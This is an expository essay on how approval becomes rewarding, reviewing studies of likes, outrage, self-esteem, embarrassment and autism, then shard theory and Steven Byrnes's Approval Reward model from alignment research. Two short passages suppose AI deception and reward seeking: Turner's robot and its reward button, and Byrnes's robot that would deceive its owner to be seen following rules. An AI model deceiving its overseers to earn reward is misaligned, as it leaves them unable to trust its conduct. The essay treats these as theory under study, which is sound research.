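The fisherman's calculation depended on how badly the villagers would take the theft, how likely they were to find out, and how much he would lose if they valued him less. Evolution may have made people care about the loss, but they have to learn at least some of what causes it. In a follow-up to the 2016 study, Americans and Indians rated acts that the researchers expected to matter more in one country than in the other. The American set included yelling at a maid and telling a sibling that her daughter should whiten her skin. Americans' shame at these acts correlated at .96 with other Americans' disapproval, but only at .40 with Indians' disapproval. Indians' shame correlated at .63 with Indians' disapproval and at −.14 with Americans'.

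These figures are rough because the set had only eight acts. The Indian set, which included calling one's father by his first name, gave a different result. Indians expected to be much more ashamed of these acts than Americans did, with average ratings of 4.01 and 2.14, but both groups put the acts in much the same order.

Landers and Sznycer go further and argue that teaching and reinforcement are unlikely to cause shame to develop. Their reason is that socially conditioned fears are hard to get rid of. This is weak support, because a learned fear can also last a long time, as it did in Solomon's puppies. Even if every community cares about standing, approval could be a learned reward in all of them, and the studies of adults can't distinguish that from an innate concern.

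How much other people's bad opinion matters also seems to depend on where someone lives. The review *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride* describes collectivist cultures as placing more emphasis on shame. Sznycer and others found in 2012 that East Asian participants were more prone to shame than Western ones, partly because they thought new relationships were harder to form where they lived. Losing a friend's respect matters less when another friend is easy to find. A woman who moved from a village to a large city might therefore become less prone to shame without changing her mind about what is shameful.

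## Likes, social reward and patients who lose embarrassment

Social-media platforms record every like, so psychologists can study approval without asking people what they think of each other, as researchers in villages usually must. These records let psychologists test the learning rule on approval from real people, over months or years instead of a single session.

### A lever on Instagram

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of them used Instagram. The rest belonged to forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where popularity was less likely to earn them money. The researchers modelled posting like the lever-pressing of a rat that can press whenever it wants, and tried to predict how long each user would wait before posting again.

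Their model balances two costs. Posting again at once takes effort, while waiting means going without likes, which matters more to someone whose posts have been earning a lot of them. Users learn their average rate of reward from prediction errors, much as the girl learned what to expect from her father. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a user who leaves τ days between posts and has been averaging R likes a day faces

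total cost = 8/τ + Rτ

The first term is the effort and the second is the likes missed. If R is 2, their sum is 10 for a gap of one day between posts, 8 for two days and 10 for four, so the user should post every two days. If R rises to 8, the sum is 20 for half a day, 16 for one day and 20 for two, so she should post daily.

For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the full model fit the data better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average pace whatever the response. When a user's estimated reward rate was high rather than low, the gap between Instagram posts was about 18 per cent, or eight hours, shorter. On the forums, the gap was shorter by 8 per cent for men's fashion, 16 per cent for women's fashion and 18 per cent for gardening.

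However, a steady pace is a weak standard of comparison. Someone who has just taken up gardening enthusiastically may post more often and take better photographs, so likes and posts increase together without either causing the other. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Each meme received up to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce. This shows that likes can make people post sooner, though the effect was modest and the session short.

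When Lindström and colleagues sorted users by how they seemed to learn, one of the four groups was almost unaffected by likes. Instagram users with many followers also seemed to find each like less rewarding. The researchers mention an earlier study that fits the theory badly, in which people wrote worse posts after their earlier ones were rated negatively.

### Learning to be outraged

The Instagram model predicts when people will post but not what they will say. To study what people say, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program to recognise moral outrage in tweets. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, they applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about the forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked United Airlines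 plane.

When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day they tweeted. The researchers controlled for how much people tweeted and for the response to their other tweets. The effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, perhaps because they already knew what their followers liked. An unexpectedly good response predicted more outrage in both groups, but an unexpectedly poor response predicted less outrage only among users who had tweeted about Kavanaugh. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more easily than missing likes.

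People also learned from one another. Users surrounded by others with extreme political views expressed more outrage, even after the researchers allowed for the users' own politics, and they responded less to likes. They could see in their newsfeeds how others talked, so they had less need to learn by trial and error. But angry people may also choose to follow other angry people.

Two experiments, with 120 people each, addressed that problem. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network, then made 30 choices between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Half the participants saw nine outraged tweets among the 12, and the other half saw none. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes in both networks. On their first choice, before receiving any likes, people from the outraged network chose outrage by odds of nearly five to one, while the others preferred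 the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. Both groups then chose outrage more often, but the increase was slower among people from the outraged network. Most of them had chosen outrage from the start and had less left to learn, so the slower increase doesn't show that they cared less about likes.

The researchers told participants to collect as many likes as possible and gave them an incentive to do so. The experiments therefore show that people can learn what others approve of by watching and by trying, but not that people want approval, because participants could have treated the likes as points in a game. Twitter users chose their own goals, but the researchers couldn't control the likes they received. Users may also have taken likes as a sign that their followers cared about the subject.

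### Thumbs up from strangers

Pride and shame change how people feel about themselves, as well as what they do. In *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem* (2017), Will, Rutledge and colleagues asked 40 people to upload a personal profile. A week later, they lay in a scanner and learned, one at a time, whether 184 strangers liked them. A computer had made up the verdicts. Each stranger belonged to one of four groups, and participants knew which groups approved more often. The groups' approval rates ranged from 15 to 85 per cent. After every two or three verdicts, participants rated how good they felt about themselves.

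The equation that best fitted their ratings was, apart from random noise,

self-esteem = B + w(e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …)

B is the person's baseline, e₁ is the prediction error for the latest verdict, e₂ is the error for the one before it, and so on. Each error is the feedback (1 for approval, −1 for disapproval) minus the feedback the person expected. The weight w sets how much errors matter, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly they fade. The scale runs from 0 ("very bad") to 1 ("very good"), and the averages were about 0.73 for B, 0.04 for w and 0.65 for γ.

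Suppose a woman at her baseline knows how often each group approves. She expects 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 from the most generous group and −0.70 from the least generous. A member of the most generous group dislikes her, and then a member of the least generous group likes her.

| Verdict | Expected | Received | Error | Self-esteem afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | −1 | −1.70 | 0.73 + 0.04 × (−1.70) = 0.662 |
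| Second | −0.70 | 1 | 1.70 | 0.73 + 0.04 × (1.70 − 0.65 × 1.70) = 0.754 |

If the first stranger had liked her, as she expected, the error would have been only 0.30 and her self-esteem would have risen to 0.742. She also adjusts her expectations, but slowly. At the average learning rate of 0.04, the first verdict lowers her expectation for the generous group from 0.70 to about 0.63.

If a person knows how much approval to expect, her self-esteem will therefore average out at her baseline, whether she gets a lot of approval or very little. Will and colleagues conclude that self-esteem reflects recent changes in one's standing more than the total acceptance one has received. Low, Hopper and colleagues (2022) took up the same idea in *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval*. This idea may help explain why one bad review can so upset an admired person.

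For the average participant, the model accounted for about a third of the variation in self-esteem. It did better than a model that included the verdicts but not the expectations. When participants watched strangers judge somebody else, their own self-esteem didn't change in the same way, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants with lower self-esteem and more anxiety and depression reacted more strongly to surprising verdicts. That result is less certain, because the researchers were relating nine features of the model to a battery of questionnaires in only 40 people.

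Like the learning rule, the equation doesn't account for whether approval is deserved, so an unexpected compliment should raise self-esteem by the same amount whether or not it is earned.

### Electric shocks and shared blame

A fall in self-esteem could come with either shame or guilt, and a newer model is meant to separate what leads to each. In *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 42 people each played a game with three others. All four estimated a number of dots, and if anyone got it wrong, another person supposedly received an electric shock. The other players were working for the researchers, and the victim didn't exist. The researchers varied the strength of the shock and how many of the others had also made a mistake. Participants could then give the victim money, and after the game they rated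 how guilty and ashamed each outcome had made them feel.

A stronger shock increased guilt about three times as much as it increased shame. Having fewer people to share the blame with increased both emotions, but it increased shame more. Guilt was about twice as strongly related as shame to how much people gave.

The best model of their payments was simple:

tokens given = κ × (strength of shock ÷ number of people who were wrong) + η

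Here κ is how much a person pays for each unit of her share of the harm, and η is what she pays regardless. If both are 1, she gives five tokens for a level-four shock that was entirely her fault, and two if all four players were wrong. With κ and η fitted to each person, the formula predicted the exact payment 31 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance. But it has no term for guilt or shame, so it would work equally well for someone who felt nothing and was only dividing the cost. It also doesn't include learning from reward.

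Zhu and colleagues think their results support the evolutionary theories, in which guilt responds to harming someone and shame to the threat of being devalued. But the shame could also come from performing badly. A player who is the only one to get the dots wrong is fully responsible for the shock, but she has also done worse at the task than everyone else. Attributional theorists would expect that to cause shame even if nobody got a shock. To separate responsibility from ability, experimenters could tell players that all four were wrong but that the computer had picked one person's answer at random to decide the shock. That player would be responsible without looking less able than the rest.

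### Money and reputation in the striatum

Researchers cite brain scans as one reason to treat likes as rewards. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people while they gained money or learned that they had a good reputation. Both increased activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of its input from dopamine neurons, and the active areas overlapped. The researchers took this as support for a "common neural currency" for rewards. In the self-esteem experiment, unexpected approval also went with more activity in the lower part of the striatum.

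Overlap on a scan is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. Different neurons in the same block could be responding to money and to praise. Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, argue that the two rewards share a neural code as well as a location. But even a shared code might represent only how much a reward is valued and not why, just as a loaf of bread and a bus ticket can both cost £3 though people want them for different reasons.

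Comparing approval with money in brain scans also doesn't show whether approval is a learned or an innate reward. Money is a learned reward, so we would expect responses to the two to overlap if approval were learned too. But we would also expect an overlap if approval were innate, because the striatum registers prediction errors about primary rewards as well.

The striatum responds to many other events, including giving to charity and watching someone else succeed (*The role of the striatum in social behavior*). In *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, money and social rewards activated similar areas while people waited for them, but the activity differed when the rewards arrived.

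Some people with dementia seem to stop caring about approval while still enjoying money and sugar. This should be hard to do if approval worked just like those other rewards.

### Watching yourself sing "My Girl"

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia is a progressive disease that first affects personality and social behaviour, often while memory is still fairly good. According to *Loss of Cells—Loss of Self*, people in the early stages of the disease still have many simple emotional reactions, but their self-conscious emotions and their ability to recognise what others feel are severely impaired.

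Sturm, Sollberger and colleagues (2012), in *Role of right pregenual anterior cingulate cortex in self-conscious emotional reactivity*, studied 27 people with the disease and 33 healthy older people. Everyone watched a video of themselves singing karaoke while the researchers recorded their bodily reactions and behaviour. They also watched a sad film, because some people might react less to anything emotional. Those who showed less embarrassment tended to have a smaller right pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain on its inner surface. No other region predicted embarrassment, and the relationship didn't depend on whether someone had dementia.

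Sturm told Live Science that "When you lose this region, you lose this embarrassment response." The study supports a more cautious conclusion, because it compared brain sizes and reactions across people and didn't follow anyone as the region shrank. Sturm and colleagues think the area helps produce the bodily side of embarrassment. A man with the disease might therefore know that he sang badly, and even mind, without his heart racing. He might also no longer work out what a viewer would think, or no longer care.

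Some people with the disease develop a stronger appetite for sweets and alcohol. So the pleasures of taste can survive, or even grow, while embarrassment fades. This is hard to explain if responding to approval requires only the brain systems that respond to sugar. But the karaoke study didn't measure its participants' interest in sweets, and the disease damages several parts of the brain, including areas that help people restrain themselves.

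*The Neural Signatures of Shame, Embarrassment, and Guilt* describes a narrower kind of damage, caused by operations that destroy tissue in a neighbouring area, the dorsal anterior cingulate, to treat pain that nothing else relieves. Afterwards patients still feel pain and can say where it is, but it no longer distresses them. They also become less concerned about other people's opinions. This area therefore seems to contribute to several kinds of distress, including distress about reputation. *Behavioural expression of ictal embarrassment*, a case report, describes epileptic seizures that instead make a person behave as if embarrassed, so the outward signs can apparently occur without being triggered by anyone's opinion.

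### Donations in private and in public

*Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2011) compared ten autistic adults with eleven non-autistic adults. According to The Transmitter's *Peer pressure*, each person received $45 and answered 50 requests to give some of it to UNICEF, knowing that one answer, picked at random, would count. Some requests were good value, such as giving up $4 so that the charity received $16, and others were poor value. Participants answered once in private and once while somebody watched and wrote down their choices.

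The non-autistic adults agreed to more donations when someone was watching, but the autistic adults did not. The autistic adults had noticed the observer, because both groups did better on a simple attention test when someone was with them. The researchers concluded that autistic people cannot take into account what others think of them.

A later experiment makes that conclusion doubtful. *Reputation management* (2013) tested 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults, and again the autistic adults gave no more to charity when watched. But half the participants could also give money to the observer, who would later have a chance to give some back. In this half, autistic adults gave the observer more when watched, though the increase was smaller than for non-autistic adults. They must have had some idea of how their choices would look. With only about ten people from each group in this half, the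 size of the difference is uncertain.

Research on children is also mixed. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, the non-autistic children were no more generous when somebody watched them, and some of the autistic children protected their reputations when these were plainly at stake. *Audience effects* reports that around 30 per cent of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder. These people fear being judged, so they do care what others think.

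The donations can also be interpreted in the autistic adults' favour. They gave slightly less overall, but they made much the same decisions whether or not anyone was watching, and like the others they tended to refuse requests that cost them more than the charity would get. We would expect this of people following an internalised standard. The non-autistic adults' generosity depended partly on an audience. There is no reason to assume that ignoring the observer reflects a deficit, although an experiment with ten people could easily miss a small effect of being watched.

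### The number that stands for approval

The learning rule can describe both groups of donors. If a stranger's good opinion is worth 1 to someone, she will learn to give more in front of strangers. If it is worth close to 0, she will give the same amount in public as in private. The rule can't explain why one person values strangers' good opinion more than another does.

All the models of learning from approval are limited by the assumption that approval is already rewarding. Lindström and colleagues fed in the number of likes, and Will and colleagues entered a 1 for every thumbs up. Given those numbers, the models account fairly well for how much people do what others approve of, how quickly they adjust and why surprises affect them most. But if Instagram paid its users a penny for every like, people who wanted only the money might space their posts in much the same way as people who wanted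 admiration, and Lindström and colleagues' model would fit both groups equally well.

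## Two accounts of how approval becomes a value

The models of likes and thumbs up start with a number for how much approval is worth, but the origin of that number still needs explaining. Two explanations come from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems want what their designers intend. Alignment researchers study people because humans start with a few simple rewards and end up caring about much else. For example, someone who wanted milk and warmth as a baby may, forty years later, want to deserve the good opinion of a teacher who has died.

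Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory in 2022. Steven Byrnes has set out his account, which includes Approval Reward, in a series of essays since 2024. All three assume that the brain learns by reinforcement from a limited set of innate rewards, and Pope and Turner acknowledge taking much of their picture of the brain from Byrnes. They disagree with him about whether evolution could have built a reward that responds to how other people feel about us, or whether our concern with those feelings has to develop from simpler rewards.

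### Rewards that strengthen thoughts

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses a friend's smile as an example. When a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles, the smile triggers a reward in the woman's brain. A process called credit assignment then picks out the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell the joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations. After many such events, she has what Pope and Turner call a shard, an influence on her decisions that particular situations activate. This shard leads her to seek out her friends and amuse them, but it may be inactive while she fills in a tax return.

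In the learning rule, V was the value of an act. In shard theory, reward also changes the thinking that produced the act, and Turner concludes that a learner need not end up wanting reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is dealing with the rubbish and the bin at that moment, so the reward strengthens its tendency to spot rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner expects it to leave the button alone. It has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, and if it started pressing it regularly, less rubbish would reach the bin. He thinks much the same reason explains why most people refuse to give up the lives they have for pure pleasure.

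Some people reply that the learner must come to want reward, because training selects whatever earns the most of it. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected people who left many descendants, though few people try to have as many as possible.

Turner's argument was about one family of learning methods, and others dispute how far it extends. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued against Turner that a broad range of methods produce learners that aim at reward. Turner thinks people care about reward a little. He expects most people would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. De Font Reaulx describes the underlying puzzle as two conflicting demands: whatever plays the part of reward in people should be simple enough to be an innate signal, but it should also be something they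 try to achieve.

If Turner is right, what children come to care about through praise can depend on what they are thinking about when they are praised. A girl absorbed in getting the horse's legs right may come to care about drawing, while one who is watching her father's face may come to care about pleasing him. That would explain how two children with the same history of praise could end up drawing for different reasons.

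### Why genes can't point at an opinion

Turner doubts that a child could be born caring about her father's opinion. Genes can lay out the wiring behind the eye, so they can build a circuit that responds to a cute face. But a child learns the concept "he thinks badly of me" through experience, and it forms in brain cells whose location the genes can't specify in advance, so the genes can't wire a circuit to punish that thought. Turner applies the same argument to thoughts about death, family and other people's status.

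Perhaps such concepts always end up in roughly the same place in the brain, and the genes could wire a circuit to that place. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual place would probably miss their concept of a person, yet they care about other people too.

He has changed his mind several times about the strength of this argument. In 2022 he gave a less than 4 per cent chance that evolution had built a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. He soon raised his estimate of the chance that genes can access several thoughts of this kind to 8 per cent, then lowered it to 3. He lowered it partly because of an old dispute about chicks, whose pecking had seemed innate until a researcher traced it to movements they make inside the egg. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent. By then researchers had found a way to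 control which parts of an artificial neural network learn which things, although it isn't clear that genes do anything similar in the brain.

Critics also point to twin studies, which suggest that people partly inherit their values. Shard theorists can accept this. Mathematical ability is heritable too, and genes might affect it by changing how well certain brain regions learn, without encoding any algebra. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, Byrnes estimates that describing all our innate rewards would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections between cells. On these figures, genes might have room for a circuit that responds to approval, but not for a list of the things people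 are ashamed of.

### A boy, a crayon and a wall

Shard theory could explain how a child comes to dread disapproval without any such circuit. Suppose a two-year-old boy draws on the wall and his mother shouts. His genes can make a sudden loud voice unpleasant because his ears detect it directly, so the shout is a negative reward. Credit assignment then weakens the thoughts that led him to draw, such as noticing that he has a crayon and that the wall is blank.

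Meanwhile, he is learning to predict what happens around him, which requires no reward. He learns that his mother's face tightens before she shouts, and later that it also does so when she discovers certain things. By the age of four he has the concept "Mum is cross with me", which he uses to predict shouting, being sent out of the room and going without a cuddle. Any thought that gets him out of this situation now brings relief, whether it is to ask permission, hide the crayon or blame the cat.

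At school, a teacher speaks coldly to him and his friends leave him out of a game. Because shards depend on the situation, he might dread his teacher's disapproval and ignore his grandmother's. But many of these unpleasant events involve the idea that someone thinks badly of him, so that idea gradually starts to affect his decisions in new places too. By then he is trying to avoid disapproval itself. He might even refuse a pill that would stop him minding disapproval, because he could foresee that taking it would lose him his friends.

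This theory explains the student's embarrassment over his joke about dentists better than one in which fear attaches to movements. He learned what dentists are like in the ordinary way, and he dreads the idea of someone thinking poorly of him, so a whispered fact is enough to embarrass him. The theory also explains why punishment can make one child honest and another sly, since asking permission and hiding the crayon both bring relief.

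ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, agrees that the emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences that could make values less tied to particular situations. If the boy's mother explains why lying hurts people, he might decide to be truthful everywhere at once. The explanations in Parke's experiment seem to have helped boys resist the toys in a similar way.

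A more serious difficulty is that a learned dread of disapproval should fade. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a learned desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. Nobody scolds a grown man because a stranger on a train dislikes his coat, so he should gradually learn that strangers' opinions are harmless. A shard theorist could reply that adults still lose jobs and invitations through disapproval often enough to sustain the dread, and that people who avoid disapproval seldom find out when it is harmless. Those replies are reasonable for the disapproval of employers and friends, but they work less well for someone who is ashamed of what her dead grandmother would have thought.

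### Finding an opinion among unlabelled patterns

Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes can't locate a learned concept, but he thinks the brain evolved a way around this. Asterisk credits him with recasting the brain as two interacting systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds up everything a person knows. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards.

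According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), knowledge in the cortex amounts to a vast number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Suppose Jun tells a woman that Xiu thinks she is cute. She would react very differently if he had named Fang instead, even though the two sentences sound much alike and use the same kinds of data in her brain. Her brainstem has to produce the right reaction to each sentence without any concept of Xiu, Fang or cuteness. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

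Byrnes's solution has several steps. Imagine that a nine-year-old girl gives a careless answer in class and her teacher turns to look at her.

1. Circuits in the girl's brainstem respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face turning towards her or the sound of a voice. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "this is about a person".
2. Small groups of cells learn which thoughts usually come just before that signal, and can then switch it on themselves. The girl can therefore trigger it at home by thinking about her teacher, much as people get jittery on hearing that there is a spider behind them.
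3. The brainstem also draws her attention to the teacher, so that what she learns next is about the teacher and not about lunch.
4. For a fraction of a second, the person signal reduces her attention to her own body. Her concept of displeasure, which normally follows how she feels herself, can now respond to how the teacher seems to feel.
5. Another group of cells has learned, from the girl's own bad moods, to respond to that concept. It responds again now, and because the person signal is on, the brainstem can treat the displeasure as somebody else's.

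The genes don't have to specify where the brain stores the concept of a teacher. A quick association between the teacher's face and displeasure is enough, so the girl doesn't have to imagine being her teacher either.

Innate social rewards can therefore respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think. If the girl works out that her teacher is looking at a saxophone, her brainstem can't use that information. But her brainstem has its own signals for pleasure and displeasure, so it can respond when her teacher seems pleased or displeased.

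So far, the girl's brain has registered only that someone is displeased. It has no detector for displeasure with her, but Byrnes thinks it doesn't need one, because the circuit responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face her or says hello, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about her. If she is rewarded when other people are pleased at such moments, she will learn to want them to be pleased with her.

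Eye contact is therefore a proxy for being the subject of someone's thoughts, and it should sometimes mislead. If a teacher with toothache looks up and winces, the girl should feel a brief pang, even if she realises a moment later that the wince had nothing to do with her answer.

### Friends, enemies and people who matter

The same circuit has to explain why a frown from one person hurts and a frown from another does not. Byrnes adds a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and he uses the sudden rise in arousal on noticing someone as a measure of how much is at stake. A simplified version is

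reward = F × A × P

F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, A is arousal, and P is how pleased the other person seems. These are invented values for four people who look at the girl:

| Person | F | A | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her teacher, delighted | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Her teacher, disappointed | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| A younger cousin, disappointed | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
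| A rival, annoyed | −1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.40 |

The first three are cases of Approval Reward. Byrnes calls the result Sympathy Reward when a friend is happy or unhappy but isn't thinking about her. He calls the reward for annoying a rival Provocation Reward, and it makes people want to pick fights.

Byrnes used to think we want people's approval in proportion to how much we like or admire them. He now thinks it depends on how important an interaction feels, which would explain why people care about the approval of a boss they only mildly like. He gives the example of his nine-year-old son, who craves his parents' admiration but barely cared about a four-year-old visitor who idolised him.

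Learning still plays a large role in this theory. Someone may become a child's friend by regularly bringing food when the child is hungry, and a girl may learn that an interaction with a teacher matters because that teacher decides who gets into the school play. Byrnes leaves most of the calculation of F to other circuits that he hasn't described.

### Why embarrassed people look away

Byrnes also uses the formula to suggest why people avert their eyes or cover their faces when embarrassed. Eye contact raises arousal in both people. The girl's arousal makes her more sensitive to her teacher's disapproval, and the teacher's arousal makes that disapproval stronger. If looking away halved both her sensitivity and the strength of the disapproval, it would cut the unpleasantness to about a quarter. Byrnes offers this tentatively and says the reaction could instead be innate in its own right or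 cultural.

Exposure embarrassment is harder to explain. When friends sing "Happy Birthday" to a diner, they are looking straight at him and are pleased, so F, A and P are all positive and he should be delighted, but he wants to hide. Byrnes says elsewhere that very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, which he calls being overwhelmed. That could explain the diner, and perhaps also the babies who smiled and turned away when given attention. But then this kind of embarrassment would depend on too much attention and hardly at all on approval.

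The adult judo players who were born blind also slump after losing, and they can't have learned to do so by finding that it spared them eye contact. Slumping differs from looking away, but the two often occur together in shame, and at least part of the display seems to be innate.

### An observer in the head

In Byrnes's theory, a person can receive a reward just by thinking. Suppose an important colleague says something confusing to a woman, and an hour later she realises it was a compliment. She feels good at that moment, although nothing has happened except a thought.

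*Social drives 1* explains why evolution might have allowed this. A big spider in front of you is dangerous, and genes can build a rough detector for it. A hidden spider that you know is nearby is also dangerous, but it can't be detected directly. If the brain punished only the sight of a spider, people would learn to stop the punishment by closing their eyes. Byrnes therefore thinks that the cells that learn to predict the detector's response can also trigger the punishment.

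A theory in which approval is only a learned reward lacks this feature. To show the difference this makes, the table applies the learning rule to a boy who values stealing a biscuit at −1 because of past disapproval, then steals repeatedly without anyone finding out. It leaves out the pleasure of eating the biscuits and again uses a learning rate of 0.2.

| Undiscovered thefts | Value if imagining disapproval brings no reward or punishment | Value if imagining it brings −0.3 |
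|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.53 |
| 10 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
| 20 | −0.01 | −0.31 |

His reluctance disappears in the middle column and settles at −0.3 in the last. There he stays reluctant but, as Byrnes would expect, will still steal a biscuit if it is worth more than 0.3 to him.

He thinks most people imagine how they look to others all the time, and he guesses that they do it perhaps 10,000 times a day, because each time can bring a little immediate approval. As everyday evidence, he says that when someone he respects praises one of his essays, he immediately wants to reread it. He suspects that he is enjoying each paragraph through that person's eyes. The same process could help people save for a car, since they can be proud of their self-discipline months before they can buy it.

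When the imagined observer approves, Byrnes calls the pleasant feeling pride. Shame would be the unpleasant counterpart. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, an image of getting caught and feeling ashamed comes to mind.

These feelings also shape how people see themselves. A man can feel a pain in his knee without thinking about himself, but if he pictures himself limping, he is likely to think about how he looks to others. Byrnes concludes that whether a thought about ourselves seems good or bad depends largely on what our friends and idols admire. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. She will think of walking as something she truly wants and reading as a bad habit if her friends admire walkers, and the reverse if they admire readers.

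Pride can also come from sources other than admiration. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes two ways someone might become proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses. She might admire older children who know a lot about them, or she might love the films so much that they gradually become part of how she sees herself.

### Tricking somebody you admire

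The imagined observer can object to a plan before anyone carries it out. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives the example of Alex, who admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. That thought counts against the plan, though Alex may still go ahead if he has other strong reasons.

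The girl with the borrowed horse is in a similar position. If she imagines a father who knows that she is deceiving him, she will feel bad about his praise while he is giving it. This makes the account similar to Smith's idea of the impartial spectator, except that the spectator she imagines has her father's standards, or what she takes them to be.

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when he sees it follow the rules. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he predicts that the robot would want its owner to notice it following rules, and would be willing to deceive him. The owner can reward only what he sees, whereas a person's brain can reward what she is thinking, and so can make a secret plan feel bad. Byrnes lists shard theory among the explanations of human decency that he finds wrong or unsatisfying, but a shard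 theorist might say that the robot's thoughts during training would matter more than he allows.

A reader of the essay about Alex asked what would correct an imagined observer whose opinions drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he had no solution and was trying to understand something people sometimes do. He added that a person's self-image depends on a lifetime of real approval, but that acting on that self-image isn't the same as planning to win more approval. Some people do what they are proud of even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it.

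He is less sure how long such pride can last without real approval or disapproval to support it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks shame depends on at least a slight chance of being caught, and points out that people behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist replies that some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't hope to manipulate. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble.

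One leader is weak evidence, and he had critics. In the biscuit example, the two sides disagree about whether the −0.3 stays the same or shrinks over the years.

### What anyone has found in the brain

Byrnes is most confident about the parts of his theory that apply to many animals: innate brainstem circuits that respond to simple sights and sounds, and cells that learn to predict those responses. He feels "pretty good" about the idea that shifts of attention let the brainstem detect other people's feelings. He regards the circuit for approval as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint of the same work, still describes the circuit as a sketch.

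Nobody has identified the cells that would supply the person signal. Byrnes guesses that they are in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, where many small groups of cells are involved in social behaviour. The cells for friend and enemy are also unknown. He expects two groups that inhibit each other, because hunger works that way, with one group active in a hungry animal and another in a full one. The evidence for the arousal part is better. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem, helps control arousal, and its activity can rise and fall within half a second.

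Experiments on rats offer some indirect support. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and in one study rats freed only the trapped rats they were friendly towards. But Byrnes admits that a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require it to read the other rat's feelings.

He also guesses that the cells that respond to other people's feelings are in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. Sturm and colleagues found less embarrassment in people with a smaller pregenual anterior cingulate, which is in that part of the brain. This fits his guess, but it would fit equally well if the region only produced the racing heart.

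### Who was the first to punish a liar?

One reader accepted that Approval Reward could make people follow norms, but doubted that it could make them start punishing others. If people approve of honesty, an honest person earns approval, but someone who scolds a liar earns it only if onlookers already take scolding as a sign that the scolder values honesty. Before anyone had punished a liar, nobody would have expected approval for doing it.

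Byrnes replied with a two-stage story. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth argues for sushi, which threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. No norm is involved, but everyone learns from many such quarrels that anger shows what a person is against. Later Carol, who admires Doris, sees Ella doing something Doris dislikes. If Carol gets angry with Ella, Doris will conclude that Carol is on her side. This holds whether Ella has lied or worn the wrong jeans, so the story also covers the punishment of harmless offences.

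The reader found this plausible but wanted to know what turns a friend into an enemy, and Byrnes said he hadn't worked that out in detail. With this answer, he also concedes the original point that approval can spread and sustain the practice of punishing people, but anger over conflicting interests has to start it. Shard theorists could give nearly the same explanation, in which Alice gets angry because anger has helped her get her way before.

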